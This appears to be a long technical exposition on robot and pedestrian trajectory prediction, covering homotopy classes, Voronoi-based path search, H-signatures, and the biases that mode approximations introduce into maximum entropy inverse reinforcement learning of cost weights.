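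Three people can produce the same effect without any obstacles. If they weave around one another like the strands of an ordinary hair plait, each returns to their original position after six crossings and all the pairwise angles cancel, but the plait does not come undone. Pedestrians have no reason to move like this. Kuderer et al. and Bhattacharya et al. both use homology instead of homotopy because it is much easier to compute and the two rarely differ in practical navigation.

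### From an obstacle map to one trajectory per class

Winding angles can label a trajectory but do not produce one. In 2014, Kuderer and colleagues published a method for producing trajectories.

1. **Obstacle map.** Divide the floor into small square cells and mark each one as free or occupied. The outer wall counts as an obstacle too.
2. **Voronoi diagram.** Mark the free cells that are equally far from their two closest obstacles. The program finds them by spreading waves from all the obstacles at once and noting where the waves meet. The marked cells form lines midway between neighbouring obstacles. Erase any line that runs into a corner and stops.
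3. **Reduced graph.** Keep the cells where three or more lines meet as the vertices of a graph. Each line between two such cells becomes an edge, with its length as the weight.
4. **Start and goal.** Place a temporary obstacle at each of them, so that the diagram forms a ring around it. Connect the start and the goal to the branching points on their rings, then delete the ring edges between those points. Otherwise the graph would offer several routes within the same class.
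5. **Shortest paths.** Find the k shortest simple paths from start to goal. A simple path visits no vertex twice, which excludes circling.
6. **Splines.** Look up the cells behind each path, assign a time to each cell and fit a spline to them by least squares.
7. **Optimisation.** Minimise the cost from each spline separately, with all the features and weights. The searches do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel.

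The Voronoi diagram contains a path for every class, because we can push any path away from the obstacles until it lies on the diagram, without crossing an obstacle. With a single pillar, the diagram is a ring midway between the pillar and the walls, and the graph has two simple paths from one end of the hall to the other. These paths are probably further from the pillar than the walker's path would be, but this hardly matters since the optimisation will move them.

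On this graph, winding angles distinguish every pair of simple paths. Any two different simple paths have some edge that only one of them uses. Following one path forwards and the other backwards makes a closed loop. This loop winds a different number of times around the regions on the two sides of that edge, so it must wind around at least one region that contains an obstacle. The two paths therefore have different winding angles around that obstacle. So the distinction between homotopy and homology does not matter for one person who does not circle anything.

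### The cost of the graph search

The search takes O(k · o log o) time for o obstacles. This follows from the size of the graph, which has V vertices and E edges. Every edge has two ends and at least three edges meet at every vertex, so 2E ≥ 3V. The edges divide the plane into one region per obstacle, with the area outside the diagram belonging to the outer wall, so Euler's formula for graphs drawn without crossings gives V − E + o = 2. Together, these relations give E < 3o and V < 2o. With twenty obstacles, the graph has fewer than 60 edges and fewer than 40 vertices, regardless of the grid's resolution.

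Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding one shortest path, takes time of order E + V log V, which is o log o here. The logarithm comes from keeping the unfinished paths sorted by length. The best known algorithm for k simple paths takes at most about k times as long. The formula covers only the graph search, not drawing the Voronoi diagram or optimising the splines.

Bhattacharya and colleagues search the grid directly and keep track of the class with what they call an H-signature. They treat the floor as the plane of complex numbers and choose a point ζ inside each obstacle. In its simplest form, the signature of a path for that obstacle is

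∫ dz/(z − ζ) = log(r₁/r₀) + iφ,

where r₀ and r₁ are the distances from ζ at the start and the end, and φ is the winding angle in radians. All paths with the same endpoints share the first term, so the signature separates the same classes as the winding angle. For the two crossings of the hall it is −πi and +πi.

A path's signature, like its length, is a sum over its segments, so a search can update it at each step. The search then treats a cell reached from the left of the pillar as a different state from the same cell reached from the right. It finds the lowest-cost path in each class, whereas the Voronoi method finds only a starting point. But the grid contains a great many paths in every class, which slows the search. On a map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the search took 15.5 seconds to find the ten best classes. Kuderer's program found all 249 simple paths on the Voronoi diagram in 0.7 seconds,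 on a computer of apparently similar speed.

The shortest path does not always lead to the lowest-cost trajectory, so k must not be too small. Kuderer tested this on 100 random maps of 4 by 4 metres with 20 obstacles each, using a cost made up of time, closeness and acceleration. In the worst case, the lowest-cost trajectory was in the class of the 14th shortest path. The comparison method grew random search trees from the start position. Random paths often repeat a class already found, and on three of the maps this method failed to find the right class in up to 100 attempts.

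### Adding the choices between people

The Voronoi graph covers only static obstacles. With several people, the program finds k paths for each person and forms all combinations. Four people with three paths each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. They also form six pairs, and each pair can pass on the left or on the right, so each combination has up to 2⁶ = 64 variants, for a total of up to 5,184. With n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total grows exponentially. It also grows exponentially with the number of obstacles, since according to De Groot and colleagues, a single robot can have 2^M classes among M obstacles even without circling any of them.

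Most of these classes differ only in how two people who never come near each other pass. Kuderer's program therefore begins with the combinations from the static map and looks for pairs of people who come close to each other. For each such pair, it adds a copy of the composite trajectory in which the two pass on the other side, unless the set already contains that class. Checking for duplicates is easy because the pair's winding angle in the new trajectory differs from the original by one full turn.

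The program repeats the procedure because a detour around one person can lead into the path of another. It stops when no unresolved conflict remains or when the set reaches a fixed maximum size. It resolves the earliest conflicts first, so a robot with limited time still considers both ways of avoiding the person directly in front of it.

With eight classes per demonstration, learning takes 4,800 searches, compared with 600 in the single-trajectory version. A program can compute the Voronoi paths once per demonstration because they do not depend on the weights. The alternatives between people can change with the weights, since a higher weight on closeness keeps people further apart and may remove a conflict from the list.

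### Missed classes, duplicates and several minima

A robot choosing a path needs only the lowest-cost trajectory. If its list contains the same class twice, the robot wastes some computing time but makes the same choice. Learning uses an average over the list, so duplicates and omissions change the result.

In the earlier example, the walker has one possible crossing on each side and goes left seven times in ten, and the correct weight on closeness is 0.42. If the list lacks the right side, the predicted closeness is 1 whatever the weight, while the recorded average is 1.6, so the weight falls without limit. If the left side appears twice, the model doubles the odds of going left at any given weight, and the learned weight drops to ½ log(7/6), or about 0.08. If the right side appears twice, the learned weight rises to about 0.77. With either duplicate, the features still match perfectly,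 so the mistake can't be detected from the learning.

The program can miss a class because k is too small or because it never registers two people as close. The path search can also miss one. Kuderer's search, a simple extension of Dijkstra's algorithm, stops extending paths from a vertex once about k have arrived there. If all of these paths would have to go back through a vertex they have already visited, the program rejects their continuations as loops. A longer path that arrives later could have reached the goal without a loop, but the program no longer extends it.

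Optimisation often produces duplicate trajectories. De Groot and colleagues give an example with a robot, one static obstacle and a reference path to one side of it, where one search starts on each side. The two trajectories stayed on different sides of the obstacle when the weight on following the reference path was low, but both searches ended with the same trajectory when it was higher, because the end of the trajectory was free to move around the obstacle. Kuderer's planner uses winding angles to recognise steps that change sides, and discards them. De Groot and colleagues instead draw a straight line between the obstacle and the initial trajectory at each time step, and require the robot to stay on its own side of the line. Duplicates can also appear while a robot is moving, because two classes merge when it leaves an obstacle behind. The program then has to delete one of the trajectories.

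One trajectory per class may also be too few. Suppose there is a wet patch on the floor and the cost includes a penalty for each second spent on it. The walker can go around the patch on either side, and each side may have its own minimum. But the patch is not an obstacle, so a path on one side can be shifted continuously across it to the other, and both minima belong to the same class. The optimiser finds only one of them, depending on the initial spline.

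Kuderer could not rule out that a class has several minima, but in the experiments on random maps, where the cost function included nothing like a wet patch, different starting trajectories in the same class always led to the same result. De Groot and colleagues prove a correspondingly weak guarantee for their planner. If it finds every class, picks the result with the lowest cost, and its dividing lines do not restrict that result, then the chosen trajectory's cost is no higher than that of the worst local minimum of any class.

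### Current planners and learned choices

Planners still optimise one trajectory per class, but they now find the classes differently. De Groot and colleagues connect random points in space and time instead of drawing a Voronoi diagram, so they can include the predicted motion of pedestrians from the start. They keep a new connection only if it belongs to a new class or is shorter than the one they already have for its class. Finding the initial trajectories took about 5 milliseconds on average. In a simulated crowd, they ran an unguided search alongside the guided ones, and the trajectories that the robot followed had on average less than half the cost of those from the same optimiser with a single starting point.

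*Homotopy-aware Multi-agent Navigation via Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2025) keeps the Voronoi graph and adds the times when agents pass through each part. It searches for the best path across all classes at once, so it does not have to list the classes. This saves time for a planner but would not help a learning method that must average over the alternatives.

*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (Imran, Peters and colleagues, 2026) does list the combinations, of which there are 270 in an example with five agents. The program scores each one by path length, smoothness and how closely the agents bunch together, using weights that the engineer sets by hand, and optimises only the best few. If a learning method filtered its classes this way, those fixed weights would determine which alternatives the method could take into account when learning its own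 weights. Even with the filter, Imran and colleagues limit themselves to a moderate number of agents, typically three to five.

Other methods learn from data which class to choose. Roh and colleagues predict how cars will pass one another at intersections without road signs or traffic lights. They describe each outcome by the sign of the winding angle for every pair of cars, and use a neural network to propose likely combinations of these signs. They trained the network on simulated traffic because public recordings contained too few such encounters. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025) combines a planner based on winding angles with a learned strategy.

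In *SHINE*, Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024) treat one person in a recording of real pedestrians as the robot and generate candidate trajectories in different classes. Each candidate gets one number per surrounding pedestrian, normally 0 if it passes that pedestrian on the same side as a straight walk to the goal would, and 1 if it passes on the other side. A neural network takes the recent movements of everyone in the scene as input and learns to predict how far these numbers differ from those of the path the person actually took. For example, if a candidate passes one of four pedestrians on a different side than the person did, the correct output is 0.25. The robot then optimises the candidate with the lowest predicted difference.

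The network can learn habits that no engineer has written down as a feature, but it lacks the explicit weights of a cost function, which a person could read and adjust. H-TEB, an earlier planner that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues discuss, is closer to inverse reinforcement learning. It chooses the class using a weighted sum of three hand-written terms and learns the weights from demonstrations, but it treats the surroundings as static.

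## Combining one trajectory from each class

Once a program has one optimised trajectory for each way through the hall, it can average their features and use the result as the model's prediction. A plain average would count a long detour as much as the direct route, so each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability density under the model:

E[f] ≈ Σₖ wₖ f(xₖ), with wₖ = exp(−θ·f(xₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·f(xⱼ)).

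Here xₖ is the mode of class k, its lowest-cost trajectory, and wₖ is the weight of that class in the average. The weights sum to one and follow from the costs, so they don't have to be learned separately.

Replacing the smooth distribution over trajectories with a few infinitely narrow spikes, one at each mode xₖ, gives the same formula. The spike at xₖ holds a fraction wₖ of the probability. These spikes are Dirac delta functions, hence the name Dirac approximation.

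### One update with two classes

Suppose the walker always takes 10 seconds to cross the hall, and the cost has two features, her integrated squared velocity and her closeness to the pillar, with current weights of 1 and 0.5. The left side requires a wider detour, so she has to walk a little faster there, but it keeps her further from the pillar. The optimiser finds the best crossing on each side:

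| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Squared velocity | 11 | 10 |
| Closeness | 2 | 6 |
| Cost | 12 | 13 |
| Share | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The left crossing's cost is lower by 1, so the odds in its favour are 2.72 to 1. The predicted features are 0.73 × 11 + 0.27 × 10 = 10.73 for squared velocity and 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 6 = 3.08 for closeness.

She went left in seven of her ten recorded crossings. On both sides, her crossings are slightly worse than the optimised one, with both features 0.1 higher on average. The empirical features are therefore 10.80 and 3.30. Subtracting them from the predicted ones gives −0.07 and −0.22, and with η = 0.1 the weights fall to 0.993 and 0.478. The program then optimises both crossings again, since the new weights change their features as well as their shares.

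The single-trajectory version would have used only the left crossing. Its closeness is 1.3 below the recorded average, so the weight on closeness would have dropped to 0.37 in one step, mostly because that version cannot represent the three crossings on the right.

The update has two parts. Let qₖ be the fraction of recordings in class k and f̃ₖ their average features. Then

Σ wₖ f(xₖ) − f̃ = Σ (wₖ − qₖ) f(xₖ) + Σ qₖ (f(xₖ) − f̃ₖ).

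The first sum compares how often the model predicts each side with how often the walker chooses it. In the example, the model predicts that she goes left 73% of the time, while she does so 70% of the time. The sum is +0.03 for squared velocity and −0.12 for closeness, and these changes make the right side slightly more attractive. The second sum compares her recordings with the best crossing on the side she took. It is −0.1 for both features, the same single-trajectory update that results from starting the optimiser at the demonstration.

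### A likelihood with a sum over modes

These updates climb the function

J(θ) = −θ·f̃ − log Σₖ exp(−θ·f(xₖ)).

This is the log-likelihood L with the partition function replaced by a sum over the modes. The first term contributes −f̃ to the gradient and, by the envelope theorem, the second contributes Σ wₖ f(xₖ).

With only one class, J reduces to G. With several classes, J is still concave if the optimiser finds the lowest-cost trajectory in each, because each minimum cost is concave in θ and the soft minimum −log Σ exp(−cost) preserves concavity. With several demonstrations, J is an average of such terms, one per demonstration, each with its own list of classes.

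J uses the exact cost of each recording and approximates only the normalising factor. This approximation sets the class volume, the factor by which near-optimal alternatives raise a class's probability, to one for every class. J is not quite the likelihood of the recordings under the spiky distribution, because that distribution gives zero probability to any recording that differs even slightly from a mode.

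In the earlier example with a single possible crossing on each side, the sum over modes equals the partition function exactly, and learning gives the correct weight of 0.42 instead of zero.

The improvement comes from the choices between sides. In the example with two features, multiplying both weights by a common factor c leaves the optimised crossings unchanged but makes the left one's cost lower than the right one's by c. The odds of going left become exp(c) to 1, so a record of seven left crossings and three right ones gives an estimate of c = log(7/3), or about 0.85. A walker who chose the left more consistently would get a larger factor.

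Her slight deviations from the optimised crossings still add 0.15c to the cost on average, which favours a smaller c. Setting the derivative of J with respect to c to zero gives a predicted frequency of 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 for the left side, and c drops from 0.85 to 0.20. If the average excess had been 0.2c or more, the best c would again have been zero.

The choices also provide no information about the scale c when both sides have the same cost. The model then predicts even odds for every c, so only the deviations from the optimised crossings affect the estimate of c. Learning the scale from choices therefore requires recordings of situations in which some ways through are noticeably worse than others.

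### The 2012 method for pedestrians

In *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2012) used maximum entropy learning to predict how several people walk around one another. Their method models whole trajectories and the interactions between people, so a robot can anticipate an encounter instead of reacting once somebody is close.

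Later papers differ on where this method places its Dirac delta functions. Kretzschmar and colleagues say they are at the modes of the distribution. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, instead describe "weighted sums of delta-functions representing the observed data points", and date the work to 2013.

The first description is much more credible. Three of the four people who wrote the 2012 paper also wrote the later article by Kretzschmar and colleagues, and the fourth, Kuderer, likewise calls the method a Dirac approximation in the dissertation. Spikes at the recordings would also leave nothing to learn. With one recording per situation, the predicted features would equal the recorded ones whatever the weights, so every update would be zero. With several recordings of the same situation and shares that depend on their costs, zero weights would give all the recordings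 equal shares and match the features perfectly. The confusion may come from Muench and colleagues' own method, which approximates the reward function around observed trajectories.

Muench and colleagues describe the sum as weighted. This fits the formula above, in which each spike's weight is proportional to the model's density at the mode.

Kretzschmar and colleagues report that the 2012 method underestimates the feature values in practice and gives too much probability to very unlikely homotopy classes. The walker's example has the same pattern. Her optimised crossings have lower feature values than her real ones, so learning reduces the weights to compensate. Smaller weights also shrink the cost difference between the two sides, so the model predicts the right side 45% of the time instead of 30%.

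### Choosing a class first and a trajectory second

Here, one common factor has to account for both how much the walker deviates from the best crossing on her side and how reliably she picks the better side. The successor to the 2012 method separates the two. Kretzschmar, Kuderer and Burgard published an early version in *Learning to predict trajectories of cooperatively navigating agents* (2014), and later work by Kretzschmar and colleagues and by Kuderer describes the model in full.

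In this model, people first choose a homotopy class and then a trajectory within it. If x belongs to class k, its probability density is

p(x) = P(k) · pₖ(x).

The second factor is the familiar maximum entropy distribution restricted to one class:

pₖ(x) = exp(−θ·f(x)) / Zₖ(θ),

where Zₖ integrates only over the trajectories in class k. The first factor has the same exponential form, but with its own features g and its own weights Θ:

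P(k) = exp(−Θ·g(k)) / Σⱼ exp(−Θ·g(j)).

This formula also follows from the maximum entropy principle if the average of g must match g̃, its average in the recordings. To sample a trajectory from the model, a program picks a class according to P and then a trajectory according to pₖ.

Learning also has two stages. In the first, the program learns the motion weights θ by comparing each recording's features with the expected features within its class and averaging the differences over all recordings. Kretzschmar and colleagues estimate these expectations by random sampling instead of using the mode. The sampler does not have to cross the barriers between classes because each comparison stays within the recorded class.

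In the second stage, the program keeps θ fixed and learns the choice weights Θ. The expectation of g is a sum over classes, so it needs no sampling. In a crowd, the full sum would have too many terms, so Kretzschmar and colleagues restrict it to a list of classes likely to hold most of the probability.

The order matters because one of the features in g depends on θ. It also saves computing time, because the program evaluates g once for each optimised trajectory and reuses the values in every update of Θ. With twenty demonstrations and eight classes each, it optimises 160 trajectories instead of 4,800. Sampling in the first stage uses part of the time saved in the second.

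### Features of the choice

Kretzschmar and colleagues propose three features for the choice between classes.

The first describes the side on which people pass one another. It adds up the winding angles of all pairs of people, counting each pair once, from either person's point of view. In Kuderer's units, two people who swap places have a value of +1 if they keep right and −1 if they keep left. The motion features cannot represent a preference for one side, because mirroring an encounter leaves every speed, acceleration and distance unchanged, so in an open hall both versions have the same cost.

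Suppose people in some country keep right in seven of ten such encounters. The odds of right over left are exp(−2Θ) to 1, which must equal 7 to 3, so the weight Θ on this feature is −½ log(7/3), or about −0.42. A positive weight would describe people who prefer the left. Kuderer notes that the same construction works for static obstacles if people also tend to pass those on a particular side.

The second feature counts how often someone walks through a group of people who belong together. If a walker passes one member of a family on the left and another on the right, the winding angles have opposite signs and the count goes up by one. With a weight of 1.5, splitting one group multiplies the probability of a class by exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. Kretzschmar and colleagues use the feature only when they can recognise who belongs to which group.

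The third feature is the cost of the best trajectory in the class,

g(k) = minₓ θ·f(x), with x in class k.

This feature makes a class less likely if its route has a narrow gap or a long detour. Kuderer illustrates this with two obstacles separated by a narrow passage. With a low weight on closeness, the most likely trajectories go straight through the passage. Multiplying that weight by ten makes the longer routes around the outside more likely and widens the clearance within every class. Adding a passing-side feature for the obstacles then shifts probability towards the routes that keep to the left of them.

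A robot using the model picks the class with the lowest Θ·g and follows the best trajectory in it. Kuderer considered drawing a random trajectory instead, but this would take too long during navigation and would need a way to keep the robot from constantly changing its plan. If the best-trajectory cost were the only feature, every positive coefficient would lead to the same decision. With the other features present, its coefficient determines how much extra motion cost the robot accepts to follow a convention. For example, with a passing-side weight of −0.42 and a coefficient of 0.2, keeping right lowers Θ·g by 0.84, so the robot accepts up to 4.2 extra units of motion cost to keep right.

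### Two scales instead of one

If the coefficient on best-trajectory cost is 1 and the other choice weights are zero, P(k) equals the share wₖ of the multi-mode approximation. The two-stage model therefore still uses one trajectory to represent each class when it predicts the choice, but it learns the coefficient from the choices instead of assuming it is 1.

This gives motion and choice separate scales. Suppose the walker moves so regularly on either side that the first stage multiplies her weights by ten, to 10 and 5. Her best crossing on the left then has a cost 10 lower than her best on the right. With a coefficient of 1, the model would predict that she goes right about once in 22,000 crossings, although she does so three times in ten. The second stage corrects this by lowering the coefficient to 0.085, which brings the predicted odds to seven to three without making the modeled motion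 less regular. The coefficient would be above 1 for someone who sways a lot but rarely takes the worse side.

Economists use a similar construction, the nested logit model, for choices such as choosing between car and public transport and then between bus and train. It summarises each group by the logarithm of a sum over all its options. The corresponding quantity here would be log Zₖ, which also accounts for the class volume. The minimum cost is much easier to compute, but it treats a class with one good trajectory like a class with many.

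The learned coefficient can also reveal a problem with the features. The method allows it to be negative, which would mean that people tend to choose the ways through that are worse under the model. A more likely explanation would be that the features leave out something that matters to people, such as a view or a door they want to stay near.

The separation also has a disadvantage: the walker's choices can no longer change the ratio between her motion weights. In the multi-mode update, they raised the weight on squared velocity relative to the one on closeness. In the two-stage model, they can only multiply the whole motion cost by a common factor. Suppose she dislikes narrow gaps so much that she always takes the wide side, where she stays far from the pillar anyway. Her motion then contains little information about the weight on closeness, while her choices contain a lot. But the first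 stage ignores her choices, and the second can't change that weight separately from the others. Adding the closeness of each class's best trajectory as a separate choice feature would improve the predicted choices but not the motion weights.

### Equal motion weights in all classes

The model assumes that people have the same motion weights in every class, so it can use recordings from one side to predict how people would move on the other. Even if nobody in the data went through the narrow gap, the model can compute a trajectory through it and that trajectory's cost.

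The assumption that all classes share the same weights fails if people's priorities change with the route. Someone who chooses to go through a gap may slow down and accept less space than they would elsewhere. The first stage would then learn a compromise between cautious and ordinary walking, weighted by how often each occurs in the recordings. Separate weights for each class would avoid this, but homotopy classes are specific to an arrangement of people and obstacles, so an engineer would first have to decide which classes in different rooms count as the same kind.

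### One cost function for everybody

Both the 2012 method and the two-stage model work with composite trajectories. Each encounter has a single cost shared by everyone involved, and the model assumes that they all know the cost function and work together to keep the cost low.

People can still differ within this common cost. In Kuderer's example, one person's travel time has ten times the weight of the others', and the others make way in the most likely outcome. However, they do so because everyone has agreed that this person takes priority. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for ordinary situations such as walking through an office, but not for evacuations, where each person may pursue their own advantage and a model would need game theory.

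Muench and colleagues object that the assumption amounts to a single brain controlling everybody. People would have to share all their goals and coordinate instantly, whereas real pedestrians have to guess what the others will do. To test how much coordination matters, they simulated two agents with a shared reward, both under a central controller and acting separately. The average trajectories were the same, but the variance was 1.9 times as large under central control. A learning method that assumed separate control recovered the correct weights from the separately controlled agents, but from the centrally controlled ones it learned 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6 instead of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0.

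The ratios between the weights were nearly right, but their scale was off by almost a factor of two. The Freiburg models would presumably make the opposite error with real pedestrians. Because they assume central coordination, they would predict more variation than separately acting people show, and fitting them would give weights that are too large. In the two-stage model, an error in the common scale does not affect the predicted choices much. If the weights are twice as large as they should be, the second stage compensates by halving the coefficient on best-trajectory cost. The error still affects the predicted motion, which the second stage does not correct.

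Kuderer treats the other cars on the motorway as moving obstacles with fixed paths. Treating other people this way avoids the assumption of a shared cost but causes other errors. Muench and colleagues also tested this approach on simulated agents that had different rewards and reacted to each other. The learned weights were between 61% and 78% of the true ones, and the percentage differed between features, so both the scale and the ratios were wrong. Their own method, which gives each agent a separate reward and policy, recovered both agents' weights, although in these tests the rewards were quadratic and the recordings came from the same model that the method assumes.

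## When mode approximations distort the learned weights

Suppose the walker behaves exactly as the maximum entropy model assumes, and the engineer has the right features and thousands of recorded crossings. Learning with exact feature expectations would then come very close to the walker's true weights, but learning with modes generally would not. The recordings are random draws from the distribution, while each optimised trajectory is the lowest-cost one in its class, so the two differ systematically even at the true weights. More recordings would reduce the random variation in the learned weights but would not remove this bias.

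### How much a random crossing costs

Take a mode x* and describe the trajectories around it by their deviations z = (z₁, …, z_d) in the d free parameters. Near a smooth minimum, the cost is approximately quadratic:

θ·f(x) ≈ θ·f(x*) + ½ zᵀHz.

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the cost, which measure how sharply it curves upwards in each direction. The probability density of a deviation z from the mode is proportional to exp(−½ zᵀHz), a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. Rotating and stretching the axes turns z into d independent standard normal variables u₁, …, u_d, and the excess cost becomes ½(u₁² + … + u_d²). Each square averages 1, so a trajectory drawn from this distribution costs d/2 more than the mode on average, an excess that the mode approximation sets to zero.

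For a crossing with 30 free parameters, the excess cost averages 15, with a standard deviation of about 4. Fewer than one crossing in a thousand has an excess below 5. Although the mode has the highest density of all trajectories, hardly any random crossing has a cost nearly as low.

The average excess cost is d/2 whatever the weights are. If all the weights grow tenfold, a given deviation adds ten times as much to the cost, but the typical squared deviation shrinks to a tenth, so the average excess stays the same. The features, however, exceed their values at the mode by only a tenth as much.

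The number of free parameters is partly the engineer's choice. A spline with ten segments instead of five has 60 free parameters, so the expected excess is 30, although the walker moves no differently. With the same recordings, exact maximum entropy learning would then roughly double the scale of the weights. Mode approximations have the advantage that the scale does not depend on the number of parameters once the spline is fine enough.

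The excess of d/2 is a weighted sum of the excesses of the individual features. If the cost is exactly quadratic, feature j exceeds its value at the mode by ½ tr(H⁻¹Hⱼ) on average, where Hⱼ contains the second derivatives of that feature alone and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Features that change strongly under small deviations therefore rise the most.

### Unequal inflation of features

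In a simplified example, a single number x describes the walker's crossing, the distance in metres by which she passes to the left of the straight line. Her cost function has two features. f₁ = (x − 1)² is smallest a metre to the left, where she has plenty of room, and f₂ = 4x² is smallest on the straight line. With true weights of 1 and 1, her lowest-cost crossing is at x = 0.2. The second derivative of the cost is 2 + 8 = 10, so her crossings scatter around this point with a variance of 0.1.

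| | f₁ | f₂ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest crossing | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Average recording | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1.30 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The total excess is 0.5, as expected with one free parameter, but four fifths of it comes from f₂.

Now let the single-trajectory method learn weights a and b that sum to one. It maximises G, which compares the cost of the best crossing with that of the recordings. At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one feature to the other must leave G unchanged, so both features must fall short of the recordings by the same amount:

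(x − 1)² − 0.74 = 4x² − 0.56.

The solution is x ≈ 0.287. For given weights, the crossing with the lowest cost is x = a/(a + 4b), so the learned weights are about 0.617 and 0.383 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The weight on f₂ came out lower because the scatter raised f₂ more than f₁.

When both true weights are 10, the variance drops to 0.01 and the features rise by only 0.01 and 0.04. The learned weights are then about 0.514 and 0.486.

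The bias would vanish if the scatter raised both features by the same amount δ. G would change by −δ(a + b), which equals −δ whenever the weights sum to one, so its maximum would not move. For example, if the second feature is replaced by x² and the true weights are 2 and 1, both features rise by 1/6 and the method returns 0.667 and 0.333, which is the right ratio. Under a different normalisation, a different pattern of noise would be harmless. Fixing the weight on f₁, for instance, removes the effect of noise in f₁ but not of noise in f₂.

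Operations researchers have studied the same problem for decisions such as purchases and thermostat settings. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that two existing estimators can converge to the wrong parameters even with unlimited data. Both estimators look for parameters that make the noisy observations as close to optimal as possible. Aswani and colleagues attribute the failure to measuring error in terms of the objective and the constraints, when the noise shifts the observed decisions.

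Their alternative is to choose the parameters whose optimal decisions are closest to the observed ones. This would work perfectly in the illustration, because the average recorded position is 0.2, the lowest-cost crossing for equal weights. But the problem is NP-hard in general, and the consistency proof assumes that the noise averages to zero around the optimal decision. People walking close to a pillar probably violate this assumption, since they can deviate further away from the pillar than towards it.

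Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, measured the effect in simulations. In one example, a decision-maker repeatedly minimises a linear cost whose coefficients are the unknown parameters plus known values that change each time. They added standard normal noise to the decisions, then compared the suboptimality loss, which is −G in the notation used here, with their own method, which adds a small fixed penalty on the squared size of the decision to the cost before optimising. They measured parameter error as the sum of the absolute errors, and decision error as the average squared distance between the optimal decisions under the learned and the true parameters.

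| | 50 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter error, suboptimality loss | 3.81 | 4.56 |
| Parameter error, Li and colleagues' method | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Decision error, suboptimality loss | 3.90 | 1.60 |
| Decision error, Li and colleagues' method | 3.03 | 1.33 |

With more data, the suboptimality loss gave worse parameters but better decisions. In another example, only the signs of the parameters affected the decision. The suboptimality loss shrank the parameters almost to zero but kept their signs right, so the decisions were perfect even though the parameters were useless. Accurate predicted trajectories are therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

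These experiments used linear costs and added noise to the finished decision. The walker's cost is nonlinear, and the maximum entropy model makes her deviations smaller where they would raise the cost more. The same mechanism applies to trajectories, although the experiments' figures do not.

### A flattened choice between classes

With several classes, the missing excess also affects the predicted choice between them. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the walker can take a direct way or a long way round, and that her cost is

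θ(½|z|² + detour),

where |z|² is the sum of her squared deviations, and the detour is 0 on the direct way and 1 on the long way. The true θ is 4. Her deviations are equally costly on both ways, so they do not affect the choice, and she takes the long way with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%.

The bracket is the only feature. Her deviations raise its average by d/(2θ), which is 0.25 with two free parameters, and the occasional detours add 0.018, so the recorded average is 0.268. The modes contain no deviations, so their features are 0 and 1, and their weighted average is the predicted probability of the long way. To match the recordings, the model has to predict the long way 26.8% of the time, which requires θ = log(0.732/0.268), or about 1.00.

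| Free parameters | Recorded average | Learned θ | Predicted share of the long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.143 | 1.79 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 0.268 | 1.00 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 0.393 | 0.43 | 39.3% |
| 4 | 0.518 | no positive solution | – |

With four free parameters, even a weight of zero predicts an average of only 0.5, so no positive θ can match the recordings.

With d free parameters, the recordings cost d/2 more than the modes, while a model with zero weights takes the long way half of the time. A positive solution therefore exists only if half the cost of the detour exceeds d/2, so the detour has to cost more than about d. With 30 free parameters, that is about 30 units, and the walker would take the long way about once in ten trillion crossings. This version of mode matching therefore fails completely if she takes both ways with any noticeable frequency.

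This example is extreme because one weight controls both the deviations and the detour. With separate weights, learning from the two modes would recover the correct weight of 4 on the detour, but the weight on the deviations would fall to zero or to the engineer's lower bound, if there is one. Real features usually fall between these two cases. Squared velocity, for example, depends on both the length of the route and how unevenly the walker moves along it.

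This mechanism can explain why, as Kretzschmar and colleagues reported, the Dirac approximation favoured very unlikely homotopy classes. Once the weights have shrunk, long detours have a low cost. The two-stage model avoids this source of error because its first stage uses random samples instead of modes.

An inflated probability can matter even if the robot never takes the long way itself. In *DiPA*, a method for predicting the motion of cars, Knittel, Hawasly and colleagues (2022) describe a planner that brakes hard to avoid a predicted but unlikely collision. Their problem comes from treating all predicted modes as equally likely, but learned cost weights that are much too small have nearly the same effect.

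### Lost class volume

Two routes through a hall can differ greatly in probability even when their best trajectories are equally good, because one may have many more near-optimal trajectories. For example, a walker in a wide passage can vary her path and speed with little increase in cost, while in a narrow gap every deviation increases the cost sharply.

In the quadratic approximation, the volume of a class is proportional to 1/√det H, where det H is the product of the curvatures along the main axes. Suppose the best costs are equal and the narrow way has four times the curvature in each of four dimensions. Its spread is then half as wide in each dimension, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. The correct probabilities are 94% for the wide way and 6% for the narrow one, but the mode approximation gives 50% for each.

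Small differences in spread multiply across dimensions. If the spread is 10% wider in each of 30 dimensions, the volume is about 17 times as large.

During learning, the weights have to make up for the missing volume. Suppose the wide way raises the walker's squared velocity by 2 and lowers her closeness by 4, compared with the narrow way. With true weights of 1 and 0.5, the two best crossings have equal cost. To predict the correct split of 16 to 1, the mode approximation needs a cost difference of log 16, or about 2.77. If only the weight on closeness can change and the best crossings stay where they are, this weight must rise from 0.5 to 1.19, which more than doubles the walker's apparent dislike of closeness.

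The best-trajectory cost in the two-stage model is equal for both ways, so no coefficient on it can produce a 94-to-6 split. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) approximates the distribution locally as a Gaussian, so its likelihood includes the steepness of the peak, which the best-trajectory cost omits.

### Wrong or missing modes

So far we have assumed that the optimiser finds the best trajectory in every class. If it stops early, the error in the weights can be much larger than the error in the trajectory.

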